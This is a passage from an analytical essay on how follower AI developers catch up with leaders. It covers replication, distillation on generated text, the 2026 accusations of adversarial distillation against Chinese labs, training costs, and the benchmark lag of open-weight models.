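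Leaders can also learn from methods that followers publish. DeepSeek had much less compute than the leaders, but it invented GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, and published it where the leaders could read about it. A follower gains on the leaders only if it learns more from them than they learn from it.

### Knowing that something is possible

A follower can save money even when the leader reveals almost nothing. Suppose there are ten equally plausible ways to build a new kind of model, each costs $20 million to try, and exactly one works. A developer who tries them in random order will make 5.5 attempts on average, at a total cost of $110 million. A rival who learns which one worked pays $20 million.

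If the rival learns that an approach worked but not which one, it still expects to pay $110 million. But it no longer risks all ten failing, which makes the project much easier to justify. Epoch compares this with the four-minute mile, which more runners managed after someone showed it was possible.

The best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. It did extremely well in the CASP14 contest in 2020, and within seven months a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's architecture but not the exact design, loss functions or training tricks, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the same day RoseTTAFold appeared.

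The copy, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match the real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. (Epoch read these numbers off a chart.) RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much compute. The academics reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy with a public outline and their own expertise, and some of the ten-point gap was presumably due to details they didn't have.

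The method behind OpenAI's o1 spread even faster, with DeepSeek and Alibaba following within about two months. The essay's author has also heard that Anthropic reproduced it within about two weeks of the announcement, though this is hearsay. These intervals are a bit misleading, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

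Some of this speed may be due to the kind of problem. A program can check answers in mathematics, so a developer who knows that reinforcement learning works there can quickly find out whether its own attempt is succeeding. Both the RoseTTAFold team and the developers who followed o1 also knew more than that the result was possible. OpenAI, for example, had said that it used reinforcement learning and that the model improved when it had longer to think.

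### How distillation works

In distillation, one model, called the teacher, produces outputs, and another, called the student, trains on them. The outputs can be probabilities or text, and the difference matters a lot to an outsider.

The original method uses probabilities. Suppose a text begins "She poured herself a cup of", and the teacher gives "tea" a probability of 50%, "coffee" 40% and everything else 10%. The student tries to match the whole list. Its loss at this position is

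$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{v} P_T(v \mid x_{<t}) \log P_S(v \mid x_{<t})$$

where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two lists are identical.

The other method uses only the text that the teacher writes. If the teacher happened to write "coffee", the student's loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log P_S(\text{coffee} \mid x_{<t})$$

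This is the ordinary loss from pre-training, with the teacher's text in place of text from the web. Over many samples it averages out to the first loss, so both methods push the student in the same direction. But a single word reveals much less than the whole list. A developer would need about $0.4 \times 0.6 / 0.02^2 = 600$ samples to work out that "coffee" has a probability of 40%, give or take two percentage points. Models carry over what they learn from one sentence to similar ones, so nobody has to sample every sentence 600 times, but each token of text still gives the student less information than the full list would.

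A developer who wants to match probabilities directly needs the teacher's weights or a service that reveals the probabilities, and both models must split text into the same tokens. A company can easily arrange this when it distills its own models, but customers of a commercial API mostly get text. So when governments and companies argue about distillation, they nearly always mean training on generated text, as Toner (2026) did in testimony to the US Senate in April. Epoch considers this use of the word inaccurate but common.

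Customers also choose what to ask and how often, so a developer can target particular skills, as the American think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

### What a student can learn

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 along with several smaller models that it had fine-tuned on text R1 generated. The smaller models in the table below all started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH is a broader and easier set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

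| Model | Weights in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its total number of weights is far higher.)

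The smallest student's score was 86% of R1's on MATH but only 36% of R1's on AIME. MATH is the easier test, so using it alone would overstate how well distillation into a tiny model works.

DeepSeek trained the 32B student on 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, so one pass over the data takes about $7.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, which costs less than $2,000 at the rates used above. Buying that much text from a model would cost more. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable and $15 for Kimi K3, so 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000 from Claude Fable or $60,000 from Kimi K3.

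These figures exclude the pre-training of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already paid for. They show how cheaply a developer can add reasoning to a good base model, but give little indication of what it costs to build one from scratch.

More recent results are harder to compare. Epoch reports that Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Ai2 made Olmo 3, so it reduced the number of training tokens by at most a factor of six. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, which Epoch treats as a distilled model, preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. However, OpenAI's mini models often do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

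Epoch concludes that distillation might cut the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow skill, but admits that the evidence is patchy. Lambert adds that a developer who wants a model to reason well in many settings still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning.

This extra training also means that a student can match or surpass its teacher. In April 2026 the White House said in a memo that models made by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example.

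### The accusations of 2026

Almost everyone in the industry distills models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes authorized distillation from "adversarial" distillation, and the dispute is over the adversarial kind. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation.

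Anthropic gave the most detailed account later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, the company accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign from 22 April to 5 June with almost 25,000 accounts, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

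Lambert has suggested that an exchange of this kind might contain 10,000 tokens. On that rough assumption, the alleged campaigns produced these amounts of text:

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288 billion |

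DeepSeek used 4 billion tokens to turn Qwen into a reasoning model, so the three larger amounts would be plenty for post-training. The small amount for DeepSeek could have improved particular skills, but it could hardly have been the basis of a leading model unless it was combined with outputs from other companies' models.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical records of the accounts, and that the details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it without the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

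In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adding StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's four. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already explained in its paper that the figure covered only the final training, not the earlier research and experiments.

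Part of the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after the original versions of both. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim and argued that distillation is common in both countries (in English as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September the ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows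 countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes evidence from a source other than the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained AI systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This shows that the practice exists in China, but the researchers worked for military and security-linked institutions, not the six companies.

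People have also looked for signs of copying in the models themselves. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Z.ai may have trained it on Claude's answers, but GLM-5 could also have learned this from the web, which now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. Denain and Wu give this evidence little weight.

American companies also use Chinese models to build their own. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, released in July 2026, and the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so neither company needed fraudulent accounts to get access.

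In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, collected the accusations in a report. The online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, but warns that this rests on the companies' allegations, which nobody has independently verified. SCSP also cautions that benchmark scores can't show how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering.

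The dates in SCSP's own chart suggest that engineering played a large part. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, about 3 points behind in January 2025, and about 9 points behind by November 2025. The US agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". Unless the campaigns started much earlier, they can't explain most of the catching up between September 2023 and January 2025.

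### How far copying can close the gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch concludes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that developers like these two probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage by being more efficient.

Smaller developers could try to invent better methods faster than the leaders, but the leaders can run more experiments and hire more of the best people. Some of the most valuable methods, like the transformer, also help more when a developer has more compute. Google and OpenAI came up with most of the major innovations. Still, scarcity encourages smaller developers to be thrifty, and they can try riskier designs because a failed run costs them less.

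Copying the leaders' methods helps, but even a follower that learned the full recipe on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train its own model. The leaders keep working during those months, and they can also copy the follower.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, which is why Epoch considers it the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up. If it lets a follower do with one unit of compute what would otherwise take four, a tenfold gap in compute effectively shrinks to 2.5. If the leader also becomes 1.5 times as efficient by reading the follower's papers, the gap is 3.75. Even if the leader learned nothing from the follower, copying would have to make the follower ten times as efficient to close the original gap.

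The essay appeared in April, and the leaders' spending has grown a lot since. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, yet Kimi K3, which it released in July, scores 158 on the index SCSP uses, compared with 163 for Claude Fable 5.

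That is remarkably close for a company with so much less money. Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models, as MarketWatch reported in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. K3 fits Epoch's prediction that followers narrow the gap without closing it, though copying may save more than the several-fold amount Epoch guessed.

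### If the leaders stopped sharing

Suppose that every leading developer stopped publishing research and sold access only to customers it had vetted. (Whether governments should push them to do this is a separate question.)

If the leading AI companies stopped publishing their methods, followers could still learn from papers by universities and open-weight developers. They would mainly miss methods whose advantage appears only at a scale few others can afford to test. Google published the transformer, but a company that made a comparable discovery today might keep it secret for years.

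Researchers would still change jobs. They would probably become more valuable to followers, since they would know things that nobody could read anywhere.

Followers would also still learn what is possible. A company can hide how its model works, but customers see what the model does once it is on sale, as they did with OpenAI's o1.

The restrictions would hinder distillation most, but they wouldn't stop it. Vetted customers would accumulate large numbers of conversations with the restricted models, and some might sell those conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes conversations bought from third parties as harder to stop than direct extraction. Developers could also still use open-weight models as teachers, or outputs already collected or posted online, but both would become less useful as the restricted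 models improved.

Theft would become more attractive. CNAS lists industrial espionage, distillation and acquiring more chips as the ways China could catch up. A thief who takes a model's weights doesn't need the recipe or the final training run.

Followers would have to find out for themselves whatever they could no longer copy, increasingly with agents running the experiments. If the restrictions meant that a follower had to repeat three-quarters of the leader's other work instead of a quarter, the follower's cost would more than double, from 33% to 78% of the leader's.

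## What the barrier to entry is, and for whom it falls

People who disagree about whether the barrier to entry in AI is falling often have different barriers in mind. Even if copying cuts a follower's costs to a third of the several billion dollars a leader spends, almost no one can afford that. But one person with a good graphics card can fine-tune a small model in an evening.

### Four barriers

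A developer may want to adapt a model that somebody else has released, train one as good as the best of some past year, match the best public models of today, or build something that can do what no earlier model could. The costs differ enormously:

| Goal | What the developer pays for | Recent example | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing model | Further training | The Athanor agents' version of a small Qwen model | $11,800 |
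| Match an older frontier | Pre-training with known methods | A model as good as GPT-2 (2019) | $46 |
| | | A model better than GPT-4 (2023) | $7 million for the final run |
| Match the present frontier | Large final runs and many experiments | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more |
| Lead | The largest runs, and the search for methods nobody has yet | Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion a quarter for compute and infrastructure |

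The cost of matching an old model can fall very far. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at $25,000 to $50,000. The nanochat record for matching GPT-2 is 1.65 hours on eight GPUs, which costs about $46 at $3.49 per GPU-hour, or 500 to 1,100 times less.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later, took about a sixth as much and scored 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, compared with GPT-4's 126. At the earlier rate of $2.2 million per $10^{24}$ FLOP, V3's final run would have cost about $7 million, not far from DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million.

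Nobody outside Moonshot knows what Kimi K3.1 Pro cost. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, took $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, or about $21 million at the same rate. If DeepSeek divides its compute as MiniMax and Z.ai do, it spent another $70 million to $150 million on experiments and other research, for a model that was still some months behind.

The present frontier also keeps moving, so matching it means paying again for each new generation.

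### The access effect and the performance effect

As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the price of any given level of performance falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Tucker and colleagues made the same distinction in 2020 for methods that need less training data.

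Pilz and colleagues write performance $p$ as a function of the money invested, $i$:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ converts dollars into operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Better chips raise $f_h$, and better methods raise $f_a$. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and the compute that image recognition methods needed for the same performance halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the price of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match that performance for a tenth of the price, which is a fall of roughly a factor of three a year. The price of training GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.7 a year.

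As an illustration (not a forecast), suppose that efficiency triples every year and that a certain capability costs $100 million today:

| Years from now | Access effect: what that capability costs | Performance effect: what $100 million buys, at today's prices and methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million of compute |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
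| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $8.1 billion |

After four years, many start-ups can afford the capability, but a developer who still spends $100 million gets 81 times as much effective compute as before, meaning compute adjusted for cheaper chips and better methods.

The same improvement produces both columns, so small developers can't get one effect without large developers getting the other. If a capability costs $K$ today, a developer with a budget of $i$ can afford it after

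$$\frac{\ln(K/i)}{\ln 3} \text{ years}$$

At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today will be affordable on a budget of $100 million in 2.1 years, $10 million in 4.2 years and $1 million in 6.3 years. Developers with smaller budgets always get there later, because at any given date more money buys more performance. A new capability, including a dangerous one, will therefore most likely appear first in a model from one of the largest spenders.

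Pilz and colleagues describe some exceptions. Programs that recognize handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so richer developers can hardly improve on them and smaller ones catch up. In trading or litigation, by contrast, a slightly better model might win most of the time. A leader that loses its technical advantage may also keep its customers because of economies of scale or because so many people already use its product.

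The illustration also assumes that budgets stay the same, but the largest developers have raised theirs much faster than others. If a leader's spending grows fourfold each year, as Anthropic's does, a developer with a fixed budget needs about 1.3 years of efficiency gains to make up for each year of the leader's growth. That developer waits longer and longer for the latest capability, even though the systems it can afford keep improving.

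A threefold fall in price each year may be too optimistic for small developers, since some of the most valuable methods help more at larger scale. Over about eleven years, better methods made small models only around 76 times as efficient, or 1.5 times a year. Cheaper chips raise the yearly gain to roughly a factor of two. As a capability gets cheaper, it can be built at smaller scale, where new methods save less, so its price should fall more slowly. If prices halve each year, the $100 million capability would cost $6.3 million after four years and take more than six years to reach $1.2 million. GPT-2's price has fallen somewhat faster than this, so a factor of two is probably a cautious estimate.

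### Diminishing returns

None of this settles how much the leader's extra compute is worth. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that it will eventually be worth very little. They call a model trained on a small fixed budget "meek", and they assume that loss depends on effective compute $C$ as follows:

$$L(C) = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7. Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about $10^{20}$ FLOP. Every year, cheaper chips multiply what both can do by 1.4 and better methods multiply it by 2.8, so the meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 3.92. The leader also spends 3.57 times more each year, which makes a factor of 14. After $t$ years, the difference in loss is

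$$\Delta L = 0.85\,\left(3.92^{-0.155t} - 14^{-0.155t}\right)$$

This gives:

| Years | Leader's spending on a model | Meek developer's spending | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

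The leading model approaches 1.7 first and then barely improves, while the meek model keeps improving. If the starting point is GPT-2's budget in 2019, the gap between them should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With the older value of 0.057 from Kaplan's team, the peak comes after about ten years.

It is hard to believe that a $1,000 model will ever be nearly as good as a $200 billion one, and the argument could go wrong in several places.

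A small difference in loss may still matter. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of human writing an ideal observer would need, on average, to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The number is about $2.65/\Delta L$, which is 13 tokens when the difference in loss peaks and about 80 after 15 years. The models do become harder to tell apart, as they conclude, but 80 tokens is only a short paragraph.

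Small differences in accuracy between models also add up over long tasks. If a task requires five correct answers in a row, a model that gets each answer right 80% of the time finishes the task 33% of the time, and one that gets each right 90% of the time finishes it 59% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on such tasks.

Another assumption is that methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year for everyone, but Gundlach also led the study that found much smaller gains for small models. In the long run, the gap shrinks only as fast as the meek model approaches the limit. Its remaining distance to that limit halves about every three and a quarter years if methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, but about every six years if the factor is 1.5.

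The limit also applies only to predicting human writing. Developers who use reinforcement learning have goals beyond that prediction, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model applies in that case.

In data from Gundlach and colleagues, models that cost users $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. But a model that is cheap to use may have been very expensive to train. When the researchers compared models by size instead, as a crude stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen. They call the evidence inconclusive.

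### When gaps close and when they widen

Whether a gap closes can also depend on how people measure it. Suppose one model gets each step of a long task right 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. They differ by less than one percentage point. But the number of steps $n$ that a model can string together with an even chance of no mistakes is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

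where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate per step. That is 69 steps for the first model and 693 for the second. Now let both cut their errors by a factor of ten. The difference in accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.09 points, while the difference in length grows from 624 steps to over 6,200.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turned this into a general result. (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are among the co-authors.) Let $P(C)$ be performance on some measure as a function of effective compute. The small developer's compute grows by a factor of $a$ each year and the leader's by a larger factor $b$. They call a measure "meek" if the difference eventually disappears:

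$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

Any measure with a ceiling is meek. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which is extremely slow growth. (The proof assumes that growth is reasonably smooth.)

| How performance grows with compute | The gap in the long run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It approaches a ceiling | Disappears | A benchmark score out of 100 |
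| As $\log\log C$ | Settles at a constant | None in common use |
| As $\log C$ | Grows steadily | How many times a developer has cut errors tenfold |
| As a power of $C$ | Grows faster and faster | The length of task a model can complete |

In chess, for instance, a program on any cheap phone can now beat the world champion. A richer developer's program can't do better than that against the champion, though it would still beat the one on the phone.

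The right measure depends on what the user wants to do. Fogelson and colleagues imagine a programmer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours and only wants each piece to be right. Beyond some point, this programmer gains almost nothing from a better model. Another programmer, who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, will always prefer the leader's model.

Dangerous uses divide in a similar way. Once a model can reliably automate a phishing campaign or reproduce a known software vulnerability, most of the harm may already be possible, and developers with modest budgets will eventually be able to build such a model. But there is no obvious limit to how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly.

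The theorem concerns the very long run. Even on a measure with a ceiling, the gap widens before it narrows, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that this could take a long time. It could take longer still if leading companies keep their best methods secret, since the meek developer depends on methods that everyone shares. But the leaders can keep multiplying their spending only if their revenue keeps up. For the next few years, measurements are more useful than the theorem.

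### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how long open-weight models take to match what closed models could already do. This is an imperfect test of the theory because the best open-weight models come from wealthy companies, but it does show when a capability becomes available to anyone who can download and run the weights.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first scored as high on an index of many benchmarks. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

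The lag on release day has no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Epoch averages over many days so that the result doesn't depend on a single one. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The test is lenient, because a model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the data. If its estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

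Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (September 2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It uses METR's measurements of the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} = 1.74$ times as long as open models can.

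The gap between closed and open-weight models can therefore grow even if the time lag stays constant. If the best closed model manages 12 hours, the best open-weight model manages about 7. A year later, at the same rate of progress and with the same lag, the figures would be 54 and 31 hours.

Mozilla also finds that open-weight models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, which would close the gap within a year. Dborin (2026) had already made a similar extrapolation in June, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by extending a line for one popular index until the lag reached zero. The same day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. Dborin didn't take the prediction too seriously, because he had found that the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

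The choice of tests makes a large difference. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article from August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so comparing all models on one fixed set is a mistake. Once the leading models are close to full marks on an old test, the others catch up on it, as Fogelson and colleagues describe.

Another problem with public tests is that developers can prepare for them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on tests it keeps secret. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks. Britain's AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured hacking skills with tests that resemble real attacks more closely than exam questions do.

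| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Index of many benchmarks, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
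| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, public and private benchmarks | 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months (down from 6 to 10) |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Even eight months is less than the difference in spending would suggest. Suppose a leader's spending on compute quadruples each year and efficiency triples. Its effective compute then grows 12-fold each year, so a follower with a tenth of its compute should be $\ln 10/\ln 12 = 0.93$ years behind, or about 11 months. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute should be eight months behind, and one with nearly half should be four months behind. Distillation and other copying may well explain why the actual lag is shorter than expected. The tests may also explain it, if they make followers appear better than they are.

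### What the lag leaves out

The clearest evidence that developers tune their models to public tests comes from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The model looked about as good as models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's own selection it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's results agree on familiar tests such as GPQA's science questions, where V4 Pro scored 90%, close to the 91% of Claude Opus 4.6. But on a secret test of moving programs from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus scored 60%.

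CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese competitor, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check that it was running the model properly. It found something similar in July with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the secret programming test GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Overall, CAISI rated the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

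The lag understates how far the followers are behind as developers when a leading company has a better model it hasn't released. A company may hold back its most capable model for safety or commercial reasons, and that model may be months ahead of the one it sells. These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test, so the lag measures how soon the public can get something similar to a released model.

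The cost of running a model is also a barrier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion weights at 8 bits each, which is 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 20 chips. Three machines with eight chips each would cost about $84 an hour at $3.49 per chip per hour, or $730,000 a year. A company that wanted to run thousands of agents at once would need many more machines.

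People with less hardware have to accept a weaker model. Mozilla reports that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of one index, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. In its survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a major challenge with open models, while 17% said the models weren't good enough.

Most users will pay somebody else to run the model. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives Moonshot's price as $10 per million output tokens, half that of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Prices for a fixed level of capability have fallen quickly. By Mozilla's count, using a model as good as GPT-4 became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, or roughly three times cheaper each year. But chips are still scarce, so owning them may be worth more than having the weights. Epoch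 AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

### Who is gaining

Individuals can now adapt a capable model for the price of a used car or much less, and can train a model from scratch that would have been impressive in 2019. But they are no closer to training a frontier model than they were then, because the cost of training one has risen far faster than their savings.

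Start-ups can build a business on adapted models, as Cursor did with Kimi, for as long as other companies keep releasing weights.

Public institutions have taken advantage of falling costs to build models for needs that companies neglect. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. These projects give a country or a community a model it controls, though neither is competing to build the most advanced models.

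Close to the frontier, a handful of Chinese companies gain the most. After testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of them were building models that matched China's best and the best open-weight models anywhere. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists the models that K3.1 Pro had overtaken on one index when it appeared in October. They came from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI, all well-funded companies.

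Some of these companies are young, but investors have given them a lot to spend. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Moonshot raised $2 billion in one month. The barrier to entry has fallen far enough for a young, well-funded company to come within a few months of the frontier, even as the price of a leading model rose.

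When such a company publishes its weights, other developers can avoid that barrier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is K3 with further training. K3's weights have been public since the summer, so another company could have attempted the same upgrade without paying for K3's pre-training, if it had the chips to train a model of that size and knew what Moonshot had learned about improving it.

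## Whether this makes AI progress faster

AI progress could speed up because more developers work on it, or because AI systems do more of the research. Either could happen without the other, but people often confuse them because cheap reuse of earlier systems brings in newcomers, and agents let those newcomers manage with a small staff.

### More developers, the same chips

Suppose ten developers share all the chips available for building AI, and then ten more arrive while the number of chips stays the same. Each developer now has half as much compute.

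Some of them will repeat each other's work. Imagine 100 equally promising ideas and enough compute for 100 trials. A single developer would test every idea once. If $n$ developers each choose $100/n$ ideas at random and keep the results secret, the average number of different ideas they test is

$$100\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n\right]$$

That comes to 75 different ideas tested for two developers, 65 for ten and 64 for twenty. Secrecy wastes about a third of the trials with ten developers, and hardly more with twenty. If all the developers published their results immediately, they could test all 100 ideas.

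Real researchers read the same papers and often have the same hunches, so they probably repeat each other more than this. The four Athanor agents, for example, all chose the same dataset within an hour. But newcomers with different hunches add variety. One company's managers can dismiss a good approach for years, but the managers of twenty companies are less likely to all make the same mistake.

Experiments also get smaller. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count how many near-frontier experiments a developer can run:

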